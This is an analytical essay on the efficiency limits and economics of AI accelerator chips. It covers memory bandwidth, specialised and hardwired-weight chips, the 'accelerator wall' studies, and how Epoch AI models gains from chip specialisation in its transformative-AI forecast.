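This formula assumes short conversations. In long ones, reading each user's stored results also takes time. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, running the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. The model's weights take up about 2 gigabytes, and the stored results for a 16,000-token conversation take up another 1.9. At the B300's bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second, reading those results should take 0.23 milliseconds per user, but each extra user added 0.28 in the measurements.

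That user's next token takes about 7.2 billion operations. A chip with only 30 trillion operations per second could finish them while the conversation was loading, and even the older H100 is more than 60 times as fast as that. More FLOP/s wouldn't help at any batch size in this case, because every user's conversation takes longer to load than the arithmetic takes to do.

An operator can shorten the reading by dividing the weights among several chips, but those chips then have to exchange results. Erdil estimates the time per token with N chips and short conversations as

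layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × bandwidth)

For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, 80 layers and four exchanges between chips per layer, the minimum time per token on H100s is 4.4 milliseconds, reached with about 28 chips. Beyond that, each extra chip adds more delay than it removes. Doubling the memory bandwidth would lower the minimum to 3.4 milliseconds, and halving the delay of each exchange would lower it to 2.9, so faster links help more than faster memory for users who want the fastest possible answers. The formula is crude, but Erdil finds that it predicts the top speeds of commercial services to within about a factor of two.

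### Bringing memory closer

A chip can avoid reading from external memory by storing the model in its own memory. By Horowitz's figures, reading a number from DRAM takes about 60 to 80 times as much energy as reading it from on-chip memory. But on-chip memory is small, so a large model has to be split across many chips. Each chip in Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX system has 500 megabytes of it, so Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, needs at least 64 chips. The system is fast, generating 3,400 tokens per second on that model in an independent measurement.

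Smaller transistors won't solve this, because on-chip memory shrinks more slowly than logic. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Google engineers' estimate that moving from 7 nm to 5 nm allowed only about 13% more memory in the same area.

3D stacking puts memory on top of the processor. AI chips already have stacks of DRAM, but these sit beside the processor, so all their data has to cross the processor's edges. Memory on top can connect across the processor's whole area, through much shorter wires. If this gave the H100 in the example four times the bandwidth, a single user would get a token every 0.67 milliseconds instead of every 2.7, and the chip would need 83 users instead of 333 to keep its multipliers busy. A service that already had 333 users per chip would gain nothing unless the chip also got more multipliers. The extra multipliers would produce more heat, which is harder to remove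 from a stack.

Computing inside memory avoids reading the weights at all. In the analogue version, each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, and the chip applies each input as a voltage. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. Inputs of 2 and 1 applied to cells with weights 3 and 4 produce a total current of 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which is the weighted sum a neuron needs. Electrical noise makes the result inexact, and converting it back into bits takes energy and space on the chip. The method suits weights better than stored conversations, which would require the chip to write new cells for every token.

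*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, includes both techniques among the ways to reach a thousandfold gain in efficiency. This shows that experts take them seriously, but the thousandfold gain is a research aim, not evidence that either technique will deliver a particular multiple. The H100 example gives an upper limit. If reading the weights took no time, a single user would get tokens 333 times as fast. With 32 users, each would get them about 10 times as fast, and with 333 users, no faster.

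### Using more of the chip

The B300 took 2.15 milliseconds per token for one user, although reading the weights and the conversation should take less than 0.5. Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the remaining 1.7 milliseconds to software and instruction handling. They inferred this from the pattern of delays instead of tracing the software, but a delay of that size is plausible. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) cites a delay of 4 microseconds to start each of the small programs that a GPU runs one after another. If each of the model's 28 layers needs ten of these programs, starting them takes 1.1 milliseconds.

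Better software can remove some of this delay on existing chips. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that hand-tuned software would roughly halve the GPU's disadvantage against their own design. Owners would benefit without any improvement in the chip itself, and a new chip would then offer a smaller advantage.

Another gain would come from using different hardware to process prompts and to generate answers. A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it uses each weight thousands of times and its speed is limited by arithmetic. When it generates the answer, its speed is limited mostly by memory. According to Sankaralingam, systems with different hardware for the two phases could handle 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work, yet the whole industry kept selling uniform chips. An operator can get part of this gain in software, by assigning some GPUs to prompts and others to answers.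 To get the rest, a chipmaker has to sell one chip with more arithmetic capacity and another with more memory bandwidth.

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a training run that already reaches 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from raising it. Utilisation has far more room to rise when a model generates text, mostly because the chip's multipliers are idle until data arrives from memory. Faster memory would provide that same gain, so a forecast that multiplies a gain from memory by a gain from utilisation counts it twice.

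### Automated chip design

Sankaralingam, who also co-wrote *Defying Moore*, predicts that automated systems will make purely human research on chip architecture obsolete within two years. In his main experiment, language models received design problems from 95 recent research papers, without the published solutions, and made five proposals for each. Another language model judged 471 of the 475 proposals workable and found that 232 matched the published solution. Elsewhere he reports 165 runs and only 32% exact matches for what seems to be the same experiment.

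The judging is a bigger problem than the discrepancy, because a language model's approval is much weaker evidence than a measurement, and nobody has built these designs. The experiment also started from problems that human researchers had already identified, and Sankaralingam himself considers identifying them the hard part.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa ran a more physical test, using detailed simulations of 304 circuits to estimate the speed and energy use of more than ten million combinations of a model and a chip. Those chips don't exist either. Automated search can't lower the energy of a multiplication or raise utilisation above 100%, but it may help designers approach these limits sooner. Faster design would be especially useful for chips that fit only one model.

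### How much of the model to build in

GPUs and TPUs can run almost any neural network. Exstill, the company behind Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design, wants to build a model's structure (the number, type and size of its layers) into the chip but keep the weights replaceable. Another company, Taalas, has built both the structure and the weights of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into its HC1 chip.

| System | What the hardware fixes | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Evidence |
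|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | Nothing | Qwen3-1.7B | 190 with 12 users | Measured |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | Nothing, but the weights must fit on its chips | Gemma 4 31B | 3,400 | Measured |
| Exstill design | Structure | Exstill's own, 1.7 billion weights | 19,900 with 12 users | Simulated |
| Taalas HC1 | Structure and weights | Llama 3.1 8B | 17,000 with one user | Maker's figure for a real chip |

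The speeds are not directly comparable. The models differ, and Taalas's test used only about 1,000 tokens of input, while Exstill assumed conversations of 16,000 tokens.

Exstill claims its chip would use 690 times less energy per token than a B300 serving the same number of users. In Exstill's simulations of a 5 nm circuit, one multiply-and-add on 8-bit floating-point numbers takes about 0.25 pJ. Qwen3-1.7B needs 3.6 billion of these operations per token in a long conversation, so any chip with this kind of circuit would use at least 0.89 millijoules per token for arithmetic.

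| Chip and model | Users | Energy per token (millijoules) | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B (measured) | 1 | 994 | 445 |
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B (measured) | 12 | 361 | 2,094 |
| B300, Qwen3-1.7B (measured) | 16 | 347 | 2,346 |
| Exstill chip, Qwen3-1.7B (simulated) | 1 | 3.0 | 17,500 |
| Exstill chip, redesigned model (simulated) | 12 | 0.52 | 239,000 |

Redesigning the model accounts for about a factor of six in the claimed energy savings. With Qwen3-1.7B unchanged, the Exstill chip uses 116 times less energy than the B300 at its most efficient setting, or perhaps 60 times less if better software halves the gap.

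Price-performance depends more on total output than on energy, and the chip's own contribution to output is much smaller. With the unchanged model, the Exstill chip has room for only one conversation and produces 7.5 times as many tokens as the B300 does with 16 users. Measurements of the B300 suggest that its output would level off at about 3,600 tokens per second with many more users, which would reduce the factor to five. The Exstill chip would probably cost much less to manufacture, since it has one moderate-sized die and no external memory. The gain per dollar could therefore be larger, but how much larger can't be known until the chip has a price.

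The test also suits Exstill because a GPU performs poorly when running a tiny model for a few users. A model with a trillion weights would need hundreds of Exstill's dies. Small chips could still speed up large models by drafting, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Manohararajah and Thangarasa simulated this for five large models and found speedups of up to 6.6 times for a single user.

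Taalas's HC1 chip can reach similar speeds, but the model it runs is worse than the original Llama. HC1 stores its weights with 3 and 6 bits, and Taalas acknowledges some loss of quality. Manohararajah and Thangarasa compared text from Taalas's public service with text from versions of Llama at different precisions, and estimated that HC1 is 14.6% worse at predicting text than the 16-bit model. That would make its 8-billion-weight model about as good as one with 1.7 billion. They are competitors of Taalas and their method is indirect, so this figure should be checked independently.

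A programmable chip can get many of the same gains. *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency While Retaining Programmability* (Nowatzki, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2016) models a design with many small cores, adjustable connections between arithmetic units, and local memories that the program controls. The design matched the speed of four specialised accelerators, each 10 to 150 times as fast as a CPU core. It needed 3.8 times the area and 4.1 times the power of the accelerator for deep neural networks, but only about half the area and power of the one for database searches, although it was slower on some searches.

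Flexibility added the most overhead for neural networks because their 16-bit arithmetic units were so small that the adjustable wiring around them used most of the area and power. Using numbers with fewer bits could make this overhead worse, although modern GPUs reduce it by applying each instruction to a whole matrix.

A fourfold penalty is far below the hundredfold gap between Exstill's chip and the B300 because much of the B300's disadvantage comes from external memory. A programmable chip with enough on-chip memory would avoid that disadvantage too, and the Groq 3 LPX already works this way. Exstill's energy figure therefore overstates how much designers have to give up to keep a chip programmable.

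### What if the models change?

A chip takes about 18 months to design, while AI models change within months. The obvious danger for a narrow chip is that nobody wants its model any more when it arrives. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, turns a version of this worry into a formula. It divides a chip between specialised and programmable circuits and gives the time for a job as

time = (1 − S) ÷ (1 + (R − 1)x) + S ÷ (1 − x)

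Here x is the specialised fraction of the chip, and R is how many times more efficient the specialised circuits are at the work they can do. S is the share of the work where more computation keeps improving the result. Lu assumes developers keep changing how they do this part, so it has to run on the programmable circuits.

Suppose S is 0.5 and R is 10. The best choice is to specialise a sixth of the chip, which cuts the time from 1 to 0.8. If S is 0.9, no amount of specialisation helps. The reason is that specialising a small fraction x saves about (1 − S)(R − 1)x on one part of the work but adds Sx to the other, because fewer programmable circuits remain. The saving is larger only if

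R > 1 ÷ (1 − S)

The specialised circuits must therefore be more than 2 times as efficient when S is 0.5, 10 times when S is 0.9, and 20 times when S is 0.95.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that work which benefits from more computation can't use specialised circuits. Matrix multiplication is the clearest counterexample. Larger models keep improving by doing more of it. Designers have successfully specialised chips for it because the operation stays the same when the models change. Lu cites TPUs in support of the conclusion because they specialise in matrix arithmetic in general instead of one model. The formula is best read as an argument against building the details of a model into a chip.

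Those details do change. Agrusa and colleagues trained models that combine ordinary attention, which looks back at every earlier token, with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. A chip with a standard transformer built into its circuits couldn't run them.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa reply that some jobs last much longer than the models that do them. Companies use small models to screen prompts for safety, draft tokens for larger models and choose an agent's next action. A company could retrain a model with the same structure for each job and load the new weights onto the chips it already has. In Lu's terms, S would be low for such work, and even a modest advantage could justify a specialised chip. But new weights can't give a chip more room for context. Exstill's chip has room for twelve conversations of 16,000 tokens, and an agent that works with long documents could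 soon need more.

### How long a narrow chip has to last

A company that designs a narrow chip has to use it for long enough to recover the cost. Suppose the company now rents GPUs for a steady job and could switch to a narrow chip. K is the total cost of designing, making and running the narrow chips, and G is the yearly GPU bill they would replace, measured at the time they are ready. GPU prices for the same work keep falling, so the company saves less each year. If r is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the yearly improvement in GPU price-performance, the savings over T years are

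G × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

Setting this equal to K gives the break-even lifetime:

T = −ln(1 − rK ÷ G) ÷ r

At the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, r is 0.4. If K is more than 2.5 times G, the formula has no solution, so the chip never pays for itself.

The table uses the $542 million estimate for a 5 nm design and assumes the design takes 18 months. It also assumes making and running the narrow chips costs a tenth of today's yearly GPU bill, which is an invented figure.

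| Yearly GPU bill today | Yearly GPU bill when the chip is ready | Total cost of the narrow chip | Break-even lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $165 million | $572 million | Never |
| $500 million | $275 million | $592 million | 4.9 years |
| $1 billion | $550 million | $642 million | 1.6 years |
| $2 billion | $1,100 million | $742 million | 9 months |
| $5 billion | $2,750 million | $1,042 million | 5 months |

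Design cost matters a great deal to smaller buyers. If the design cost $280 million, the lower estimate for a 5 nm chip, the company with a $500 million GPU bill would break even after 1.6 years instead of 4.9. Growing demand would also shorten break-even times, because the chips would replace more GPU spending.

A chip with built-in weights needs a new version for every new model. Taalas expects to produce each version in about two months. If a new version cost $50 million to design, another invented figure, a company with a $500 million GPU bill would recover that cost in just under three months. That is a good investment if the company keeps each model for a year, but a poor one if it changes models every three months. With replaceable weights, the company would pay for the design only once, and the chip would remain useful until the company needed a different model structure or longer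 conversations than the chip could hold.

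## Do the gains from specialisation end when transistors stop shrinking?

For a computation that never changes, the gains from specialisation probably end soon after transistors stop shrinking. Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because dedicated chips brought one enormous gain and nearly all the later improvement came from better transistors. Neural networks haven't followed that pattern so far. Developers keep changing the computation, and chipmakers keep adding new kinds of hardware for it. The best-known argument that the gains from specialisation will run out included a forecast for neural networks, and a later chip beat that forecast several times over with older transistors than it assumed.

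### Separating a design from its transistors

Specialised chips are made of transistors, like any other chip, and *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) argues that there are a limited number of ways to arrange a fixed number of transistors for a fixed task. Once designers have found the good arrangements, they can make chips faster only by using more or better transistors. The "accelerator wall" is the point where no good rearrangements remain and designers can no longer get more or better transistors.

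To see how far past progress depended on transistors, they define the chip specialisation return:

chip specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain from better physical hardware

If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one, and physical improvements alone would have made it five times as fast, the return is 2. This is close to the architecture gain in the earlier formula, but here the physical part includes larger dies and higher power limits as well as better transistors. The return also includes everything else, so a better algorithm or compiler raises it even if the chip stays the same.

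Nobody can measure the physical part directly. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimate it with a model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, together with published equations for how the speed and power of a transistor change from node to node. The model first estimates how many transistors fit on a chip:

transistors = 4.99 billion × (area in mm² ÷ node in nm, squared)^0.877

A 100 mm² chip has 5 billion transistors at 10 nm. At 5 nm it has about 17 billion, rather than the 20 billion that would fit if density quadrupled, because designers find it harder to fill a more complex chip.

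The model then limits how many of those transistors the chip can use without overheating. For nodes from 10 nm to 5 nm, the limit is

billions of active transistors × clock speed in GHz = 2.15 × watts^0.402

An 800 mm² chip at 5 nm has room for about 104 billion transistors. At 1 GHz and 800 watts, it can use only about 32 billion of them. This limits its potential speed to about 300 times that of a small 45 nm chip, instead of about 1,000 times.

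These formulas are averages over many products. If a company packs its transistors unusually densely and doesn't publish the count, the extra speed is counted as a gain from better design. Small differences in the return are therefore not very informative, but a return of 2 out of a total gain of 500 is hard to attribute to this kind of error.

### Bitcoin, games, video and image recognition

Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the model to four kinds of work. One was running the image-recognition neural networks AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014) on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure after manufacture.

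| Chips | Process nodes | Total gain in performance | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs, per mm² | 130 to 16 nm | 510 | 1.7 |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 180 to 28 nm | 64 | Below 1 for the best chips |
| GPUs running games | 65 to 16 nm | 13–16 | 1.0–1.6 |
| FPGAs running AlexNet | 28 to 20 nm | 24 | Up to 6 |
| FPGAs running VGG-16 | 28 to 20 nm | 9 | Up to 6 |

Better physical hardware contributed a factor of 307 to the 510-fold gain in Bitcoin mining, or 92% of the gain in orders of magnitude. Miners repeat one fixed function, SHA-256, and there are few ways to do it better. The main algorithmic improvement, ASICBoost, gave a single gain of 20%. But part of the imbalance is peculiar to Bitcoin. The first ASIC makers used old, cheap nodes and then jumped from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, faster than anyone could improve the designs. AI chipmakers already use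 the newest nodes, so they can't make a similar jump.

The largest gain in Bitcoin mining came from changing the type of chip. The best ASICs do about 600,000 times as much mining per square millimetre as an early CPU and about 600 times as much as the first ASIC, so the first ASIC must have been about 1,000 times as good as the CPU. Later ASIC design work contributed a factor of about two to the 600-fold gain that followed. Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that a new type of chip gives a one-time gain, and that progress afterwards depends mostly on transistors.

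GPUs' return from specialisation plateaued without an initial jump, since the comparison starts after GPUs had already taken over graphics. The data cover 24 games, and generations were compared on games that both had run. The first GPUs on a new node often had a lower return than the last ones on the old node, and later designs caught up. Over the whole period, Nvidia's 16 nm Pascal generation had about the same return as its 65 nm Tesla generation. Video decoders did slightly worse. One of the best had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, but used them less effectively.

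Neural networks were the exception, with a sixfold return that came partly from mathematics rather than circuits. The Winograd transform, for example, computes two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter with four multiplications instead of six. But the fastest designs didn't have the highest returns, because their speed came from using more of the FPGA. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected returns to level off as the field matured, but said new algorithms might raise them further.

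### Why a fixed task runs out of improvements

Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, so one adder needs seven steps. Four adders working in parallel need only three steps, computing four sums, then two, then one. A fifth adder would go unused, and no number of adders could finish in two steps. Fuchs and Wentzlaff derive such limits for any task by drawing it as a graph of operations, with arrows showing which results each operation needs. The longest chain of arrows limits how fast parallel hardware can finish, and the widest stage limits how many units the hardware can use.

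A designer can avoid the chain by storing every possible answer in a table. The table needs 65,536 entries for two 8-bit inputs and about 4 billion for four. Real designs have to use far smaller tables, which is why good designs for the same task end up similar.

In simulations of 16 small programs, parallel units contributed most of the speed gains and better transistors most of the energy savings. Fuchs and Wentzlaff count parallelism as dependent on transistors, since every extra unit needs some. This is the right way to count when predicting what happens once transistors stop improving, because the gains require both architecture and transistors and end as soon as either stops contributing. It arguably gives architects too little credit, since CPU designers had the same growing supply of transistors and their chips ended up improving by about 3% a year.

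In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call it a paradox that fixed, parallel and well-studied tasks are the best candidates for special hardware but also the ones where designers run out of improvements soonest. They name deep learning as a field where returns were still rising.

### The projections to 5 nm

The industry roadmap that Fuchs and Wentzlaff used treated 5 nm as the final node. They took the best designs at each level of physical potential, fitted two curves to them, and extended both to a 5 nm chip:

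linear: performance = a × physical potential + b

logarithmic: performance = a × log(physical potential) + b

Each added unit of potential brings the same improvement on the linear curve, while on the logarithmic curve each doubling of potential does, so improvements become steadily harder to get. They found that the linear curve generally fitted performance better and the logarithmic curve generally fitted energy efficiency better. The ranges below run from the logarithmic result to the linear result.

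| Chips | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video-decoding ASICs | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| GPUs running games | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Bitcoin-mining ASICs | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |
| FPGAs running neural networks | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |

For video decoders, the same data give a gain of a factor of 3 or a factor of 130, depending on the curve fitted to the data.

All these totals include the gain from moving to 5 nm transistors, so 2.1–3.4 does not measure the room left for specialisation alone. Fuchs and Wentzlaff assume a 572 mm² FPGA running at 400 MHz and 150 watts. By their model's formulas, it would have about 6.8 billion transistors at 20 nm, all of them usable, and about 40 billion usable transistors at 5 nm, or six times as many. If the best existing design already used a 20 nm chip of that size and speed, a total gain of 2.1–3.4 would mean that the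 specialisation return falls by roughly half. The projection thus implies that designers get worse at using their transistors, because its curves, fitted to a few years of FPGA designs, rise more slowly than the number of usable transistors.

### What later chips achieved

The projection for neural networks was 3.0–4.6 trillion operations per second and 86–112 billion operations per joule. The stated gains imply that the best designs in the data reached about 1.4 trillion operations per second and 32 billion per joule.

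One FPGA had nearly reached these projections before the study came out. *FPGA-based Accelerators of Deep Learning Networks for Learning and Classification* (2019), a review, reports a design that ran VGG-16 at 2.94 trillion operations per second using 23.6 watts, or about 125 billion operations per joule. *Towards Efficient Convolutional Neural Network for Domain-Specific Applications on FPGA* (2018) lists a result at the same speed on 16 nm technology. The speed is close to the lower projection for 5 nm, and the energy efficiency is above the higher 5 nm projection. The energy figure is doubtful, since the review also gives 23.6 watts for another, much slower board. The design also ran AlexNet at only 0.85 trillion operations per second, and the projection covered both networks.

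A later AMD card allows a better test. According to AMD's *VCK5000 Versal Development Card for AI Inference*, the 7 nm card processes 506 images per second with VGG-16, at 31 billion operations per image. That is 15.7 trillion operations per second, 3.4 times the higher projection for 5 nm.

| VGG-16 | Node | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd design | 16 nm | 2.9 |
| Projection (AlexNet and VGG-16) | 5 nm | 3.0–4.6 |
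| AMD VCK5000 | 7 nm | 15.7 |

Unlike an ordinary FPGA, however, the AMD chip has a built-in array of programmable processors, called the AI Engine, beside its reconfigurable circuits (AMD, *DPUCVDX8H for Convolutional Neural Networks LogiCORE IP Product Guide*, 2022). The card also uses 8-bit numbers, while several of the older designs used 16-bit ones. By the square rule for multipliers, halving the length of the numbers could make the arithmetic up to four times as fast. Dividing 15.7 by four gives 3.9, which is inside the projected range.

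Shorter numbers could therefore explain the projection's whole error. But the projection still fails as a limit on specialisation, because shortening numbers is one of the main ways to specialise a chip for neural networks. The AI Engine raises a similar problem. If it makes the card a new type of chip, the result fits the pattern of one-off jumps, but then the projection limits only the gains within one type. Forecasts depend mostly on how many new types designers will find and how large each jump will be, and the projection leaves both open.

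The GPU results have the same weakness, because they measure games and stop with Nvidia's Pascal generation, just before Nvidia added Tensor Cores. For neural networks, architecture made Nvidia's H100 at least 30 times as fast at peak as its K20X. For games, the gain from architecture was at most 1.6-fold, because GPUs already suited games, but nobody had yet adapted them to neural networks.

The neural-network data also cover only four years and only image models, which depend much less on memory than text generation does. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that every mainstream GPU has far too much arithmetic capacity and too little memory for generating text. If they are right, designers can still make the most widely used AI chips better suited to text generation, one of their main jobs, without smaller transistors.

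### When more performance means more silicon

Transistors kept shrinking after 5 nm, and AMD now sells a chip with parts made at 2 nm. *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026), a successor to Wentzlaff's earlier study, examines what happens if shrinking continues but slows down. It models accelerators over the eight nodes after 3 nm, ending at A1.8, which is named for 1.8 ångströms (0.18 nm). If designers keep their current approach and want performance to grow as it did in the past, chip area has to rise at least 78.4-fold and manufacturing cost at least 117.4-fold.

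Spread over eight nodes, that means about 73% more area and 81% more cost per node. An 800 mm² die would grow to about 63,000 mm², larger than Cerebras's wafer-scale processor. The effect on price-performance depends on how much faster the extra silicon makes the chip. If performance doubled with each node, it would rise 256-fold over all eight, but performance per dollar of manufacturing cost would rise only 2.2-fold. If performance grew by less than 81% per node, each dollar would buy less computation than before.

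This limit differs from the one in 2019. Chips could keep getting faster, but buyers would have to pay for most of the improvement. The 117-fold increase is also conditional, because a company facing that bill would settle for slower growth.

Yu and Wentzlaff propose several remedies:

- Stacking layers of silicon gives a chip more area in the same footprint. The heat per square millimetre multiplies, but they find that it levels off for a limited number of layers, so liquid cooling can keep all the circuits running. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) describes a commercial version that splits each block of a processor across two bonded tiers.
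- Designers can put fewer functions on each chip, or make accelerators less specialised.
- One reconfigurable accelerator can replace several single-purpose ones that are idle most of the time.
- Designers should plan for chips to stay in service longer, since buyers will adopt new nodes more slowly.

Stacking reduces a chip's footprint but not the amount of silicon it needs, so it helps more with the size limit and the length of wires than with the cost. The reconfigurable accelerator saves area only if it replaces enough other accelerators. The programmable design by Nowatzki and colleagues needed 3.8 times the area of a dedicated neural-network accelerator, so it would have to replace at least four accelerators of that size to save any area. A phone chip may well have that many, with separate blocks for video, photos and speech. A datacentre AI chip uses most of its area for one kind of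 work, so sharing an accelerator between tasks would save much less.

Longer service lives could help AI buyers more, and would also give narrow chips more time to recover their design costs.

### Are the easy gains gone?

In a talk in January 2026, Hennessy said that the first decade of domain-specific architectures was near its end and that designers had largely used up the easy gains. He called for new algorithms, models, architectures and manufacturing technology, designed together. This is the judgement of someone who helped make the original case for specialised chips, but he did not estimate what gains remain.

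His own figures for Google's TPUs show no slowdown yet in the growth of peak speed. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers rose 50-fold from the second generation to the seventh, including a fivefold rise from the v5p to the v7. Newer transistors and additional silicon explain part of the increase, but shorter numbers don't, because the format stayed the same. Memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold over the same generations. This gap supports his view in one respect, since multipliers are easier to add than bandwidth.

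The strongest argument that the gains from specialisation won't end soon is that one more change in the type of chip could outweigh many years of ordinary progress. In *Defying Moore*, a simulated 12 nm design beat Nvidia's 7 nm A100, which suggests that commercial chips are well short of the best possible architecture. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) goes much further and proposes building the weights of gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, into a set of chips.

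Building a model's weights into chips in the obvious way would require over $6 billion of masks. The proposed design stores the weights in the pattern of metal wires above the transistors, which packs the weights 15 times as densely. It also lets the chips share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including all the most advanced ones, and cuts the cost of masks 112-fold. The one-off cost would be an estimated $59 million to $124 million. The study claims about 250,000 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as a GPU, and 1,047 times as many tokens per joule.

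Those ratios make the GPU look worse than it is. Dividing 250,000 by 5,555 gives a GPU baseline of 45 tokens per second, which looks like the speed when serving a single user. The proposed chips, which nobody has built, also have a total area of 13,232 mm², about 16 times that of an H100, so the advantage per unit of silicon is closer to 340-fold. Running the GPU with large batches could eliminate most of the remaining advantage when conversations are short, but not when they are long. The real advantage could be anywhere from a few times to a few hundred times.

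Even a gain at the high end would happen only once. Like SHA-256, the arithmetic for a fixed model doesn't change, so once its weights are in the wiring, later versions of the chip would depend on better transistors for further gains, as Bitcoin mining chips did. A developer could still improve the model, but would have to pay for new wiring layers each time.

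## How is the range of future gains written as a probability distribution?

A forecaster who doesn't know whether specialisation will bring a further gain of a few-fold or a few-hundred-fold can assign a probability to each. Epoch AI did this in 2023, in an interactive model that forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. The model gives an 80% chance that specialisation will make AI chips between 10% and 78% faster each year, on top of ordinary GPU progress, until the total gain reaches 250-fold. The yearly rate varies between runs of the simulation, but the 250-fold ceiling is fixed.

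### The forecast that uses it

In this forecast, transformative AI means AI that, if widely used, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The method, called the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Epoch AI uses the formula to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose scientific writing a human judge could barely distinguish from an expert's. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains that this assumes a model whose work looks like an expert's is as competent as the expert. Transformative AI becomes possible in the first year when spending on a training run × operations per dollar × the gain from better algorithms exceeds the computation required. Specialisation affects the forecast only through operations per dollar.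 With the default settings, the condition is met by 2030 in 57% of runs of the forecast and by 2050 in 85%, though Epoch AI presents these figures as the result of extending current trends, not as its overall view.

### Adding specialisation to ordinary GPU progress

The calculation of operations per dollar begins with the speed of each year's best GPU. This baseline comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, in which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) fitted trends to 1,948 GPUs. In their projection, the best GPU's speed doubles every 2.69 years, which is growth of 29% or 0.11 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and levels off around 2033. The speeds are for 32-bit numbers without Tensor Cores, so the trend leaves out the features that did most to adapt GPUs to neural networks. To allow for further gains of that kind, Epoch AI multiplies the baseline by a second factor:

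speed in year t = baseline speed in year t × specialisation gain

specialisation gain = 10^(h × (t − 2022)), up to a maximum of 250

The parameter h is the yearly gain from specialisation, in orders of magnitude. If h is 0.1, the total gain grows by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, every year and reaches a factor of 10 in 2032.

Epoch AI intends h to cover changes to parallelism, memory, data handling and number formats. Some of these raise utilisation without changing a chip's peak speed, so "speed" in this model is closer to useful work per second than to the figure on a specification sheet. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes the definition shown to users of the interactive tool, which describes h as the yearly improvement from specialisation "over and above the default projections". Anyone choosing a value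 for h therefore has to subtract gains already included in the baseline. The parameter also excludes economies of scale and lower profit margins, which the model doesn't represent.

### How two percentiles fix the curve

Epoch AI took the values for h from an internal poll and fitted a lognormal distribution to them. The logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve, here with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The quantity itself can't be negative, which makes sense if nobody expects chips to become less suited to AI, and the distribution's long upper tail gives very fast outcomes a small probability.

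On any bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. If a is the 10th percentile of h and b is the 90th, then

ln a = μ − 1.28σ

ln b = μ + 1.28σ

Adding the two equations gives μ, and subtracting them gives σ:

μ = (ln a + ln b) ÷ 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) ÷ 2.56

Two percentiles are enough to determine the whole curve. Epoch AI gives it as Lognormal(μ = −2.30, σ = 0.715). The median of h is therefore e^−2.30, or 0.10 OOM a year. The 10th percentile is e^(−2.30 − 0.92), or 0.04, and the 90th is e^(−2.30 + 0.92), or 0.25. These are round numbers, so μ and σ were probably calculated from a poll interval of 0.04 to 0.25.

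If so, the median of 0.10 may not be anyone's estimate, but just the geometric mean of 0.04 and 0.25. A normal distribution through the same two percentiles would have a median of 0.145, which would raise the median gain by 2030 from sixfold to 14-fold. It would also give a 4% chance that specialisation makes chips slower each year, which is a good reason to prefer the lognormal. But reporting an interval of 0.04 to 0.25 doesn't imply a choice between the two medians.

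For comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* puts Moore's law at 0.151 OOM a year and Huang's law, the popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, at 0.279. Adding the baseline's 0.11 to the median h gives total growth of 0.21, which is between the two. With h at its 90th percentile, the total is 0.36. In nearly a quarter of simulated futures, GPUs improve faster than Huang's law until they reach a limit.

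Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Huang's law mixes number formats. That matters less here because h is supposed to include gains from shorter numbers. They also call it implausible that numbers could keep getting shorter at the past rate. This second objection applies fully to a simulation that can continue at such a rate until it reaches the ceiling.

### What the curve implies for 2030 and 2050

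Each run of the simulation draws one value of h and keeps it for every year. The table follows the runs at three percentiles.

| Percentile | h (OOM a year) | Yearly gain | Total gain by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | Reaches 250 in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.04 | 10% | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2082 |
| 50th | 0.10 | 26% | 6 | 64 | 250 | 2046 |
| 90th | 0.25 | 78% | 100 | 250 | 250 | 2032 |

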